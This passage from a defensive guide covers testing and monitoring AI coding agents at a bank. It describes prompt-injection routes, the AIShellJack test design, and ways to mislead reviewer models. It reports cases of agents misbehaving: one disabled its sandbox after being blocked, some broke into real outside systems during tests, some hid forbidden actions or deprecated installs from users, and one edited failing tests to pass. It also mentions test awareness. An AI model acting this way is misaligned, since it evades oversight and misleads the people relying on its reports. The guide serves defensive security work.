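The internal copy of approved libraries on the agents' network list can serve as the bank's package registry. If developers' machines and the build pipeline can install only from there, an invented name produces an error even if an attacker has registered it publicly. The registry must not fall back on the public one when it can't find a package. Otherwise it would fetch the attacker's package and also expose the bank to an older trick, publishing a package under the name of one of the bank's internal packages.

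The rule moves the risk to the moment when someone asks to add a package. The package's existence is little evidence that it is safe, since an attacker's package exists too. Besides the publisher and the package's age, which the approval request already shows, the reviewer should check whether other established projects use it and whether the registry has ever removed a package of that name. The reviewer should also look for real packages with similar names. More than half of the 104 names that all five models invented were one character away from a real package's name, so the agent may have meant a package the bank already has.

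A waiting period for newly published packages gives other people time to discover malware, though urgent security updates will need an exception. The bank should also pin each package to the reviewed version, as it does with plugins. The payments change adds no packages, so it also passes this check.

### Tests that the assistant did not write

The developer asked for a test along with the repair, and the agent wrote one that sends a $50 transfer with an empty reference and checks that it goes through. The test passes, but this only shows that the code does what the agent wrote it to do.

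An independent test starts from the bank's payment rules. Someone who hasn't seen the new code writes a rule that a customer's transfers may never exceed the daily limit, whatever the other fields contain. A program then generates thousands of transfers with different amounts, sometimes leaving optional fields empty, runs them through the system, and checks each customer's total. The $5,000 transfer with no reference breaks the rule and fails the test, which is the first check to catch the change.

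The agent must not be able to edit these tests, or it may change a failing test to make it pass. The bank can use a second model to draft the tests, provided it gives that model the written rule and not the agent's code. A model that sees the code could copy the agent's mistake into the tests.

Every test has to pass, because a planted fault may affect very few cases. Štorek and colleagues found that for 49% of the tasks in one test set, their attack got at least one model to write faulty code that still passed more than 90% of the tests. One such fault appeared only when a list had a single item. Tests also cover only the rules that someone has written down, and in an old payments system some rules may exist only in the code.

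### Review by a second person

If the bank had no test for the limit, the change would reach a human reviewer without having failed any checks. The reviewer would see three added lines and no deletions, which makes the missing check easy to overlook. Reviewers can look for such omissions by asking what the old path did that the new one doesn't. For code that moves money, the bank can turn this question into a short checklist covering limits, sanctions screening, duplicate payments and approvals.

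The reviewer should be someone other than the developer who gave the agent the task, and should know where the idea for the change came from. The filter's source labels can show that an outsider's ticket was in the context when the agent wrote the new branch. Large changes should be split up, because agents can produce code much faster than anyone can read it carefully.

Even experienced engineers disagree about which code is secure. Lunghi and colleagues asked two software engineers, with eight and seven years' experience, to judge the same 50 programs. They agreed on 33, and one considered 30 secure while the other considered 17 secure. Approval therefore depends partly on who reviews the code, and giving reviewers a written list of questions should reduce the difference.

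### Whether a second model can review the first

The evidence that a model can judge code is better than one might expect. In Lunghi and colleagues' study, GPT-5.1 agreed with each engineer more often than the engineers agreed with each other. It also gave the same answer as the engineers on 85% of the 33 programs where they agreed. Asking a model to criticise and revise its own work had mixed results. On RiskyPy, this raised DeepSeek's share of working and secure programs from 52.5% to 63.5%, but lowered Qwen2.5-72B's from 34.7% to 25.6%, largely because the revised programs stopped working.

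Two models may also miss the same flaws. A bank could choose a reviewer model from another supplier, but Churilov's data suggest that this doesn't guarantee different mistakes. He compared the false package names from each pair of models and found an overlap of 34% for DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, which come from different companies, and only 18% for the two Claude models. Inventing packages isn't the same as missing a flaw in a review, so the bank should measure the overlap itself by having both models review code changes with known faults.

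An attacker can disguise code specifically to get past model reviewers, rather than relying on a shared blind spot. CodeBreaker did this against GPT-4, which is now an old model, but an attacker can test disguised code against newer models in the same way.

Like the bank's review agent, the reviewing model is vulnerable to injection, even when the planted text contains no command. One starting point for INSEC's comments was a false statement that the program had already made the input safe. In the payments change, a comment saying that an earlier step had checked the daily limit could mislead the reviewing model in the same way.

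The example bank can reduce this risk by removing comments and the pull request's description before the model reads the code, although misleading variable names would remain. It can also ask the model a narrow question, such as which paths lead to `send` and which checks each path passes through. The answer would be a short list that the human reviewer can compare with the code. If the list is missing a path, or shows one without a limit check, the reviewer knows where to look.

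## Running adversarial tests before approval and after each change

The example bank has chosen its filter, access limits and code checks largely on evidence from other people's systems. It has to test these controls together by attacking its own systems. Testers plant text where an outsider could, give the agent an ordinary task and record what happens. The bank runs these tests in eight steps, before it approves an assistant and again whenever the assistant changes.

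1. Define the outcomes that must never occur.
2. Choose routes from the map, starting with the highest ranked.
3. Build an isolated copy of the systems involved, with fake secrets.
4. Write attack cases, each with a harmless twin.
5. Run the cases repeatedly.
6. Score each run by what happened in the system, whatever the model said about it.
7. Fix what failed.
8. Run the failed cases again, along with reworded versions, and then the whole set.

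### Forbidden outcomes and harmless twins

The bank lists specific events and the evidence that would reveal each one, because "resists prompt injection" is too vague to test. Many of these events follow from the purpose statement it wrote for each agent.

| Forbidden outcome | Routes to try | Evidence that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| A secret or restricted file leaves the bank | Tickets, error reports, pull requests | A fake secret appears in the network log, a comment or a commit |
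| The agent changes its own instruction files, settings or list of tool servers | Tickets, copied repositories | The files' fingerprints differ after the run |
| The agent installs an unapproved package | Tickets, library documentation | The network proxy's log shows the download |
| A payment escapes a check | Tickets, pull requests | An independent test sends a payment that breaks a rule |
| The review agent acts outside its pull request | Library release notes | The code server's log shows the action |

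Each attack case specifies a route, the planted text, the developer's request and the forbidden outcome. Each case has a twin that differs only in that the planted text is harmless. For the merchant's ticket, the harmless text could be a paragraph of the same length that mentions the configuration but contains no instructions.

If the agent can't finish the repair in the twin, the version of the test without an attack, the defences may be obstructing real work. Testers can also use the twin to see what the agent does without an attacker. If the agent opens the configuration file in both versions, it is probably investigating the fault, so testers shouldn't count that as a successful attack.

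### Making sure the copy is isolated

The test copy should use the same agent version, settings, filter and tool servers as the developers, but with invented customers and a payments system that moves no money. The fake secrets should look real, and each should be unique so that a leaked one can be traced to its file and test run. The copy also needs a simulated attacker's server to receive stolen data.

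Testers can be wrong about whether a copy is isolated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during tests. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found only three of the incidents, because the search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access.

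In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately left internet access on, which was then its standard practice in cyber tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The institute has since changed that practice.

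These tests measured hacking ability with the models' cyber safeguards off, so an agent repairing a payment run is much less likely to attack outsiders. But faulty isolation is common in ordinary systems too. Brauchler (2026) writes in *AI Security in Financial Services* that his company, NCC Group, regularly finds supposedly isolated AI systems at financial firms that share infrastructure with other services or hold credentials for internal applications. Before every test, the bank should try to reach an outside address and several real internal systems from inside the copy. A firewall outside the copy should log all traffic and block everything except the connection to the model service.

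The copy should also be realistic, because a model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, flagged that they might be in a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

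In Anthropic's automated audits of Mythos 5.2, an AI judge linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. The audits covered general behaviour, so the percentages may not apply to injection tests. The bank can make its tests less obvious by reusing old tickets with the customer details replaced, but some good results may still occur because the model recognised the test.

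### AIShellJack as a model of test design

Liu and colleagues measured the success rates of 41% to 84% for Copilot and Cursor with AIShellJack, a test system they built. It is a useful model for a bank's own tests because it measures what agents do on a real machine.

The attacks came from Atomic Red Team, a public library of small tests that security teams use to check their monitoring. Each test matches a technique in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Liu and colleagues turned the tests into 314 instructions covering 70 techniques. They removed words such as "steal", which a real attacker would avoid, and planted each instruction in a rule file for an open-source project. A program then opened the editor, prompted the agent to refactor the project according to the rules, waited up to 180 seconds and logged every terminal command.

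The team ran all 314 payloads on five projects with Cursor choosing the model, and on one of those projects with four other combinations of product and model, for a total of 2,826 runs. The tests used 2025 versions of the products, Cursor 1.2.2 and Copilot in Visual Studio Code 1.102, and both ran commands without user approval.

| Product and model | Projects | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
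| Cursor, automatic choice of model | Five | 66.9% to 84.1% |
| Cursor, Gemini 2.5 Pro | One | 73.9% |
| Cursor, Claude 4 Sonnet | One | 69.1% |
| Copilot, Claude 4 Sonnet | One | 52.2% |
| Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Pro | One | 41.1% |

For Cursor with Gemini, the paper also gives 76.8%, but only 73.9% fits its breakdown of failed attacks.

An attack counted as successful if the agent ran the target command, even if the command didn't achieve its full effect. The scoring program compared the logged commands with the expected ones and accepted loose matches, because agents can use different commands for the same task. Two researchers checked 339 results by hand and found that the program had identified successful attacks with 99.1% accuracy, and that the agents had fully carried out 89.6% of those attacks. Counting only completed attacks would lower the highest success rate from 84% to roughly 75%.

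The attacks' success rate also depended on the attacker's goal. When Cursor chose the model, 91% of attempts to explore the system worked, compared with 68% of attempts to obtain credentials and 56% of attempts to send data out. The last figure matters most to a bank but is one of the least certain, because it comes from only nine payloads.

Liu and colleagues also used 20 of the payloads to test changes to the developer's request and to how the planted text presented its instruction. Between 15 and 19 of the 20 attacks worked for each request. Changing the presentation had a much larger effect, with one version working 19 times out of 20 and another never working. A bank whose test attacks all fail may therefore just have written them badly. The August 2026 paper that Vaughan summarised found instead that the developer's task matters more than the planted text. The results may differ because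 the agents in AIShellJack found and read the rule file whatever the task was. Until someone settles the question, the bank should vary both the task and the planted text.

In another experiment, the planted text contained an instruction to put the malicious command into the project's source code. In 277 of 314 runs (88%), the agent wrote code containing the malicious patterns, and that code could run the next time a developer started the program. A test that logs only terminal commands would miss this, so the bank should also compare the project's files before and after each run.

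The study has some gaps that a bank should fill in its own tests. It ran each test only once, delivered every attack through rule files, and included no matching harmless files to show which commands the agents would have run anyway.

*How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, repeats the 2025 rates without new measurements but also lists later flaws, some of which worked without automatic approval. In Claude Code, a poisoned configuration file could run code before the developer saw the prompt asking whether to trust the project. In Cursor before version 2.3, commands built into the terminal could run even when the list of permitted commands was empty. The bank's tests should therefore include cases in which a developer opens a project and types nothing. Suppliers' own tests from 2026 suggest that newer models follow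 far fewer planted instructions, so the 2025 rates are a poor guide to current products.

### Scoring what the agent did

An agent's own account of its work is unreliable evidence. Anthropic reports that during internal use, a near-final version of Claude Opus 5 fetched a web page with a command that its instructions ruled out, and did not tell the user. An agent can also say it will send a file and then not send it. Testers should score runs from logs that the agent can't alter. For each run, they should record whether the agent attempted the forbidden action, whether a control stopped it, and whether the outcome occurred.

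If the tests pass with every defence switched on, the bank can't tell which defence was responsible. It should also run the cases with the filter off, and then test the access limits using a script instead of a model. The script proposes forbidden actions directly, such as uploading a configuration file, and the hooks, sandbox and network list should block every one. This test costs almost nothing to run and doesn't depend on finding wording that triggers a forbidden action from the model.

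When a test case ends with a developer approving an action, testers should save a screenshot of what the developer saw, because Brauchler reports that some interfaces show a reviewer one action while the model performs another.

### How many trials a result needs

An agent can resist an attack on one run and follow it on the next, so a single clean run proves little. If an attack has a true success rate of p, the chance of no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate, which is close to 3 ÷ n. After 300 trials with no successes, the true rate could still be about 1%.

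An attack that succeeds 1% of the time can be dangerous if the attacker can keep trying. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Comparing two versions of an assistant takes more trials. If the success rates are p₁ and p₂, the number needed for each version is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance (the test's power) of detecting a real one. To detect a rise from 2% to 5%, the bank needs 7.84 × 0.0671 ÷ 0.0009, or about 585 trials per version. With 300 per version, it would miss the rise about half the time.

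Model fees are not a good reason to run too few trials. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A trial with 12 turns, 40,000 input tokens per turn and 10,000 output tokens in total would cost about $4.24. Running 300 attack trials and their 300 twins would then cost about $2,500, and comparing two versions with 585 trials each would cost about $5,000.

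### Why attempts are not independent

The calculations above assume that every trial has the same chance of success and that no trial affects another. Repeating the same case breaks this assumption. Suppose the testers write ten cases and run each 30 times with no successes. If the agent always responds to a given case in the same way, those 300 trials count as only ten, and the true rate could be as high as 26%. Running 100 different cases three times each gives much stronger evidence with the same number of trials.

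Suppliers' results show how far real attempts can depart from independence. The table compares measured success rates with those expected from the single-attempt rate if attempts were independent. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for GPT-5.6 Sol from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), and those for Claude Opus 4.6 from the technology news site VentureBeat.

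| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |

The measured rates are lower, probably because the scenarios differ in difficulty. The first few attempts succeed in the easy scenarios, and most later attempts are repeated failures in the hard ones.

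Adaptation, by contrast, raises an attacker's chances, because the attacker learns from each failure and the tenth attempt may be better than the first. Once a text works, the attacker can also send it to every agent at the bank. The 63% in the earlier example could therefore be too high or too low, and the bank can't tell which from the single-attempt rate. It has to measure the success rate over repeated attempts directly, for instance by allowing an adaptive attacker 200 attempts at each scenario and reporting the share of scenarios in which at least one succeeded.

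### Fixed suites, automated search and human testers

The costs in this table use the $4.24 estimate for each trial.

| Method | Cost | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed suite of cases | About $2,500 for 300 trials and their twins | Known attacks that work, including any that a change has let back in | Attacks that nobody has written down |
| Automated search | About $850 per scenario for 200 attempts | Wording that beats this particular model and filter | Attacks that depend on knowing how the bank works |
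| Human testers | Weeks of skilled work | Chains of weaknesses across systems, and flaws in payment rules | Small changes in success rates, because people can't repeat their work hundreds of times |

Automated search needs a quick way to score each attempt. Scoring is easy when the attacker wants a fake secret to reach a server, but much harder when the goal is a payments change that looks correct and skips a limit. A person who knows that the support mailbox feeds the ticket system, and that empty references cause failures, could think of the payments attack in an afternoon. People also did better than automated search in the contest run by Nasr and colleagues.

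Brauchler recommends starting with threat modelling and then running white-box tests, in which the testers receive the system's design and settings. At the example bank, the testers would receive the route map so that they could spend their time on attacks instead of rediscovering the connections.

The bank can run the fixed suite after each change, add automated search whenever the model changes, and bring in human testers before the first approval and at least once a year. If the bank is subject to DORA, a threat-led test could cover some of the human testing.

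### Reading a supplier's robustness results

Suppliers usually report the results of injection tests in a system card, a document they publish with a new model. A percentage in a card means little unless the reader knows what the attacker targeted, how many attempts they had, whether the attacks were adaptive, and whether the supplier's safeguards were on.

| Model | Target | Conditions | Attack success |
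|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 attempts, safeguards off | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 attempts, safeguards off | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 attempts, safeguards on | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding | Adaptive, 200 attempts per scenario | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding | Adaptive, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser | Safeguards off | 31.5% |
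| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser | Safeguards on | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Connections to other services | Known attacks | 3.7% |

The setting in which an agent is attacked can affect the result more than the choice of model. Opus 4.6 resisted every coding attack, but attacks usually succeeded when it worked through a graphical interface. If the editor agent also operates a browser to test the bank's website, the coding result covers only part of its work.

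The result for Fable 5 comes from Digital Applied's (2026) summary of the June 2026 card. Before relying on it, a bank should check whether 0.41% is a share of attempts or of scenarios. If it is a share of attempts, and attempts were independent, an attacker making 200 attempts per scenario would succeed at least once in about 56% of scenarios. In practice, successes cluster in some scenarios, so the true share would be lower, but it could still be far above 0.41%.

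The safeguards made a large difference to Opus 4.8's results in the browser. Some safeguards are built into the supplier's own product, so a bank that uses the same model through another company's editor may not get them. The bank's results could then be closer to the figure measured with safeguards off.

A score of 0% also has a margin of error. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. If these were a random sample of the situations a browser agent encounters, up to about 2.3% of those situations could still be vulnerable. Anthropic reports that attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time with safeguards off and extended thinking on.

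A bank can learn less about coding from OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5. VentureBeat reports that the card's only injection result is a score for robustness to known attacks on connectors, which link the model to other services. The score fell from 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking to 0.963, so the failure rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. The card doesn't report an adaptive attack or a separate coding test. Anthropic, by contrast, tested Opus 4.8 in four settings with an adaptive attacker, then paid outsiders to spend a week looking for weaknesses.

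Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, states that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test in the card. The agent tests included Claude Code and ran without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in production. In the same tests, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated. A bank that worries about dishonest employees should test separately for refusal of malicious requests, since a model can resist text planted by an outsider and still help a malicious user.

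Independent demonstrations can give much higher attack success rates than suppliers' cards, such as the 85% reported for fake error reports in AgentJacking. Researchers usually refine an attack until it works and then report how often that one attack succeeds, while suppliers average over many scenarios, including some in which every attack fails. A bank can expect results closer to the suppliers' against a casual attacker and closer to the demonstrations against someone who has prepared an attack for the bank's set-up.

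### Release criteria and retesting

The example bank sets its release criteria before testing starts, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results. It chose the numbers itself.

1. The controls block every forbidden action that the script proposes.
2. On each of the two highest-ranked routes, no forbidden outcome occurs in 300 trials spread over at least 100 different cases.
3. No forbidden outcome occurs when an automated search has 200 attempts at each of 20 scenarios, at a cost of about $17,000 in model fees.
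4. The agent completes at least 95% as many harmless twins as it does with the defences off.
5. If only one control stopped an attempted action, a named manager has either added another control or accepted the risk in writing.

The criterion of no outcomes in 300 trials is strict. A version with a true rate of 0.5% would pass only 22% of the time, which tempts a team to run the test again. Running it five times without changing anything would give the team about a 72% chance of at least one pass. The bank should therefore require a fix before any repeat and keep the results of every failed run.

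Removing a permission is usually a better fix than changing the filter to recognise a particular sentence. Someone other than the person who made the fix should write the reworded attacks for the retest.

Later changes call for different amounts of testing.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model, or an update to the current one | Script, full suite and automated search |
| New tool server, plugin or source of text | Script, plus new cases for that route |
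| Wider permissions or network access | Script, plus every case whose outcome the change makes easier |
| New or edited instruction file | A quick run of 50 cases |
| New version of the agent's software, the filter or the hooks | Script and full suite, including the twins |

A new model needs the most testing because newer models are not always more resistant to attacks. GPT-5.5 scored below its predecessor, and VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 in coding. Cursor's automatic mode chooses the model for the user, which makes changes hard to notice. The bank should select one model version where the product allows it and ask the supplier to announce updates.

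Instruction files change too often for the bank to run 300 trials after each edit. A 50-case run will catch a serious mistake but not a small decline, because even if every attack fails, the run rules out only attack success rates above about 6%. The bank can run the full suite once a month to check for the combined effect of many small edits.

### What the test report must record

An auditor should be able to repeat the test from the report, or at least see why the bank reached its decision. The report records:

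- the exact versions of the model, agent, filter, tool servers and instruction files, with the settings for approvals and network access
- the names of the testers, and whether any of them built the defences
- the results of the isolation checks
- the route, developer's request, forbidden outcome and harmless twin for each case
- the number of different cases and the number of repeats, as separate figures
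- whether the attacks were fixed or adaptive, and how many attempts each attacker had
- the scoring rule, with the result of checking a sample by hand
- the numbers of actions attempted, actions blocked and forbidden outcomes, with the filter on and off
- every run, including failed and abandoned ones
- the confidence limit for each success rate
- the cause of each failure, the fix, the retest result and the person who accepted any remaining risk

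Brauchler advises financial firms to keep auditable evidence of inputs, outputs, approvals and policy checks. For an adversarial test, this means saving the logs behind each result as well as the totals. The bank should store the attack texts separately and give only a few people access, because a dishonest insider could use a collection of attacks that have worked against the bank's own agents.

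## Watching for new attacks and handling an incident

A test covers only the attacks that testers knew about or could devise at the time, so after testing, the example bank has to follow news of attacks elsewhere and check its own records for signs of attack. By following the news, the bank can learn of a weakness and may be able to fix it before anyone exploits it. The bank's own records may be the only evidence of an attack that nobody has published.

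### Where news of attacks comes from

| Source | What the bank gets | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability databases, such as the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) | CVE numbers, descriptions and severity scores, in a form that scanners can use | Flaws without a CVE, and attacks that exploit no software fault |
| Suppliers' advisories and release notes | Often the first notice of a fix, with the version that contains it | Reports the supplier rejected, and fixes it made quietly |
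| MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems modelled on ATT&CK | Named techniques and case studies | Affected versions and very recent attacks |
| Lists from OWASP, a non-profit software security foundation | Common risks for language-model applications and agents, with countermeasures | Flaws in particular products |
| FS-ISAC, the financial sector's membership body for sharing threat information | Warnings from other firms, sometimes before publication | Anything members haven't noticed or won't share |

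The bank should check the databases and advisories every day and send FS-ISAC warnings straight to its security desk. ATLAS and OWASP's lists change more slowly and are most useful for finding gaps in the test suite. Security companies' posts are worth following too, because an attack such as a fake error report may never get a CVE.

### Why vulnerability databases fall short

Mittelstandcafe (2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 the NVD listed 15 entries from that year for Claude Code and 10 for Cursor. The count comes from Provimedia, which sells a checking package for AI coding tools, so a bank should repeat the search in the NVD before using the figures. Provimedia counted published entries whose descriptions named the tool itself as affected. It included Cursor's cloud agent but excluded Claude Desktop and withdrawn entries.

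Totals vary with the counting rules. By June, the tracking site stack.watch had listed 17 Claude Code vulnerabilities for 2026, including one in Claude Desktop. Another site lists the product under two spellings of the supplier's name. Its page *Anthropic claude code Vulnerabilities* has 26 records since 2025, while *Anthropics claude-code Vulnerabilities* has 34. A bank that searches for only one spelling could miss a flaw listed under the other.

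Severity scores for the same flaw can also differ. Claude Code on Windows once loaded a settings file without checking who owned it, so another user of the same computer could supply their own settings. NIST, which runs the NVD, scored this flaw 7.3 out of 10, and GitHub scored it 5.4 under a newer version of the scoring system. If the bank's policy requires urgent action above 7, it would install the fix sooner if it used NIST's score.

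These counts leave out flaws that have no entry. Poireault (2026), in *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw*, reports that OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, fixed a critical flaw on 28 September without an advisory or a CVE. The flaw let an attacker run code on a user's machine, but the maintainer considered it outside the product's threat model. Vulnerability scanners compare installed versions with lists of known flaws, so they could not flag this one. An OpenCode flaw from January, which let a website run commands on a developer's machine, received both an advisory and a CVE, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-22812* (2026). A supplier that has published advisories before may therefore not publish one for a later flaw.

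Whether a flaw gets an advisory can also depend on how the supplier judges the report. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* describes flaws that Forever Security found in coding assistants' built-in browsers. In Codex and VS Code, one click on a file in a malicious project could expose a developer's keys, and neither product had a fix on 29 October. Microsoft and Anthropic declined Forever's reports, saying the developer had chosen to trust the project, but Anthropic accepted a report that Noma Security filed the day after Forever's.

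Noma had found what looks like a closely related flaw in Claude Code Desktop's preview pane. According to Cybernews' *Claude Code's preview pane could leak your secrets*, Anthropic rated it 8.7 out of 10 and fixed it.

Some flaws will never be fixed. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) describes Glow Labs' research into sessions where an agent installed or suggested an abandoned tool server. In 98% of them, the agent seems to have recalled the package's name from its training data. One server lets a prompt injection run any command, and its maintainers said they would not fix the flaw. Developers have downloaded the abandoned packages more than 17.3 million times since July 2025, though Glow knew of no attack that exploited the flaws.

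The bank's usual tools are unlikely to detect these servers. Endpoint security software detects only a trusted program installing a public package, dependency scanners find no file that lists the package, and the software inventory records no new application. The bank therefore needs its own record of every agent, tool server and plugin, with exact versions.

### Turning a report into a test, a rule and a block

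To make sure someone acts on a new report, the example bank assigns each task to a named person and sets its own deadlines, which start when the report arrives.

| Task | Owner | Deadline | Evidence that it is finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the bank is exposed | Duty security officer | 4 hours | A list of affected products and versions |
| Block the vulnerable version, or the feature if there is no fix | Head of developer tools | 1 working day | The version or feature fails to start on sample laptops |
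| Write a test case and its harmless twin | Lead tester | 3 working days | Results with the block on and off |
| Add a filter rule | Filter engineer | 5 working days | The rule catches the test case without exceeding the route's limit on false alarms |

The block comes first because it works however an attacker words the planted text. For the VS Code flaw, the bank has no safe version to install, so it disables the browser feature. Gal Weizman of Forever also advises teams to list the projects each machine trusts and inspect every HTML file in those projects. A prompt filter rule would do little against a script in such a file, so the filter engineer can close that task with a written reason instead of adding one.

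When a tool server is abandoned, the bank removes its package from the internal registry and looks for copies already on laptops. Telling agents to check a package before installing it isn't enough. In one session that Glow examined, the agent received a notice that the package was deprecated, installed it anyway and didn't tell the user.

Security fixes that the supplier doesn't announce are harder to handle because the bank receives no report. With background updates off, the bank can limit the delay in installing them by reviewing every new version within a few days, whether or not the supplier mentions security.

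### What to record and when to raise an alert

The bank's logs should give each session a number that links everything the agent did to the text it had read.

| Event | Details to record | Alert when |
|---|---|---|
| Source read | Origin, author, fingerprint and filter verdict | A passage from a known attack turns up in another session |
| Tool call | Exact command, account and result | The agent starts a tool server or installs a package that isn't on the approved list |
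| Approval | What the screen showed, who approved it and how quickly | Someone approves a high-risk action within a second or two |
| Changed setting | Old and new values, and the program that made the change | A sandbox, hook, instruction file or network list changes outside the normal release process |
| Network destination | Full address, program and amount of data sent | An agent contacts a new address, or sends unusually large amounts to a permitted one |

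Alerts on settings changes are useful even when no planted text instructs the agent to make them. In Forever's test of Cursor, the sandbox blocked a malicious command, so the agent switched the sandbox off and tried again, though the web page contained no instruction to do so. Cursor has since fixed the flaw that started the attack.

A log that records only website names can miss a leak. Claude Code's web-fetching tool once had advance permission to open any address on Hugging Face's site. An attacker who could plant text might have used those addresses to send out encoded files, and such a log would have shown only a permitted site. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.163, according to Mittelstandcafe.

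Combining two signs can reduce false alarms. Suppose 10% of the bank's 8,000 daily tasks include an outsider's text and 1% contact a new address. If the two are unrelated, about eight tasks a day will do both, compared with 80 that contact a new address. The number that do both may be higher, since tickets often contain links. The bank should still log the other 72, because text planted by insiders or hijacked libraries could have caused some of them.

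#### Decoy secrets

A decoy secret is a realistic password or key that no legitimate program uses. The bank puts one in each developer's configuration files and alerts the security desk if anyone tries to use it. Almost nobody has an innocent reason to do so, so this alert, unlike most, is rarely a false alarm. If every laptop and repository has a different decoy, the bank can also tell where the stolen one came from.

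An agent may have a good reason to open a decoy file, so opening one should create only a log entry. An agent that tries the key inside is more worrying, even if no attacker is involved, because it is seeking access that nobody gave it. Decoys can't detect an attack that only changes payments code, and an attacker may wait weeks before trying a stolen key.

#### Storage and privacy

Keeping every prompt takes little space. With 12 turns per task and 40,000 tokens per turn, the agents process 3.84 billion input tokens a day, or about 15 GB of text. Most of this is the same context sent again at each turn. If a context grows from 20,000 tokens to 60,000 over a task, storing each piece once cuts the total by seven-eighths, to about 2 GB a day. Some monitoring products charge by volume, so the bank may still prefer to keep the full text in cheaper storage and send only the event records to its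 alert system.

Privacy is the bigger problem, because prompts can contain customer records, passwords and unguarded remarks by staff, and a complete archive would be valuable to a thief. The example bank keeps event records for a year and encrypted full text for 90 days, with passwords removed. The 90-day limit reduces the privacy risk, but an investigator may need the exact wording of a ticket that an agent read four months earlier. If an incident begins, the bank suspends deletion for the sessions involved. Two people must approve access to the full text, and managers may not use it to rate developers. Staff need to know about the monitoring, and some countries require employers to consult them first.

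### When the attacker uses a coding agent

Logs of the bank's own agents won't record an intruder who uses an agent from outside the bank. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) describes such a campaign, which ran from late September to early October. The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools* (2026) explains that ARTEX is an open-source penetration-testing agent that connects to other companies' models.

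The attacker had left directories open on his servers, and CrowdStrike found Claude Code session histories in them. One file contained instructions in Chinese on how the model should run a penetration test. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026) reports that ARTEX relied mainly on DeepSeek v4.1-flash and that the attacker ran some Claude Code sessions with GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6. Anthropic could not have stopped those sessions, which used other companies' models, just by making Claude refuse. The attacker did ask Claude where criminals sell stolen Korean data.

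The targets were outside the banks' core systems. According to The Paypers' *ARTEX agentic tool used in attacks on Korean banks* (2026), they included a mobile system for employees and a service where brokers check the progress of loans. CrowdStrike has moderate confidence that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money, but has not tied him to a known group.

It is unclear how many of the wider attacks he carried out. VietTimes' *Ngành tài chính Hàn Quốc bị tấn công mạng quy mô lớn*, citing the Yonhap news agency, reports 40 intrusions at 37 financial institutions between 30 September and 3 November, with about 473,000 records stolen. Investigators have not confirmed ARTEX's involvement in all of them. Regulators also detected more than 4.4 million scanning attempts from 21 October, mostly from addresses classified as North Korean, though officials warned that attackers can disguise their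 location (The Korea Times' *Bithumb, Mirae Asset, Daishin join growing list of cyberattack victims* (2026)).

None of these reports describes a prompt injection against a bank's coding assistant, but the case is relevant because one person with such tools can apparently attack several institutions within weeks. That leaves the bank less time between another firm's first warning and an attempt on its own systems. The bank should search its web and login records, including those on systems that partners run, for the addresses CrowdStrike published.

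### How many incidents go unnoticed

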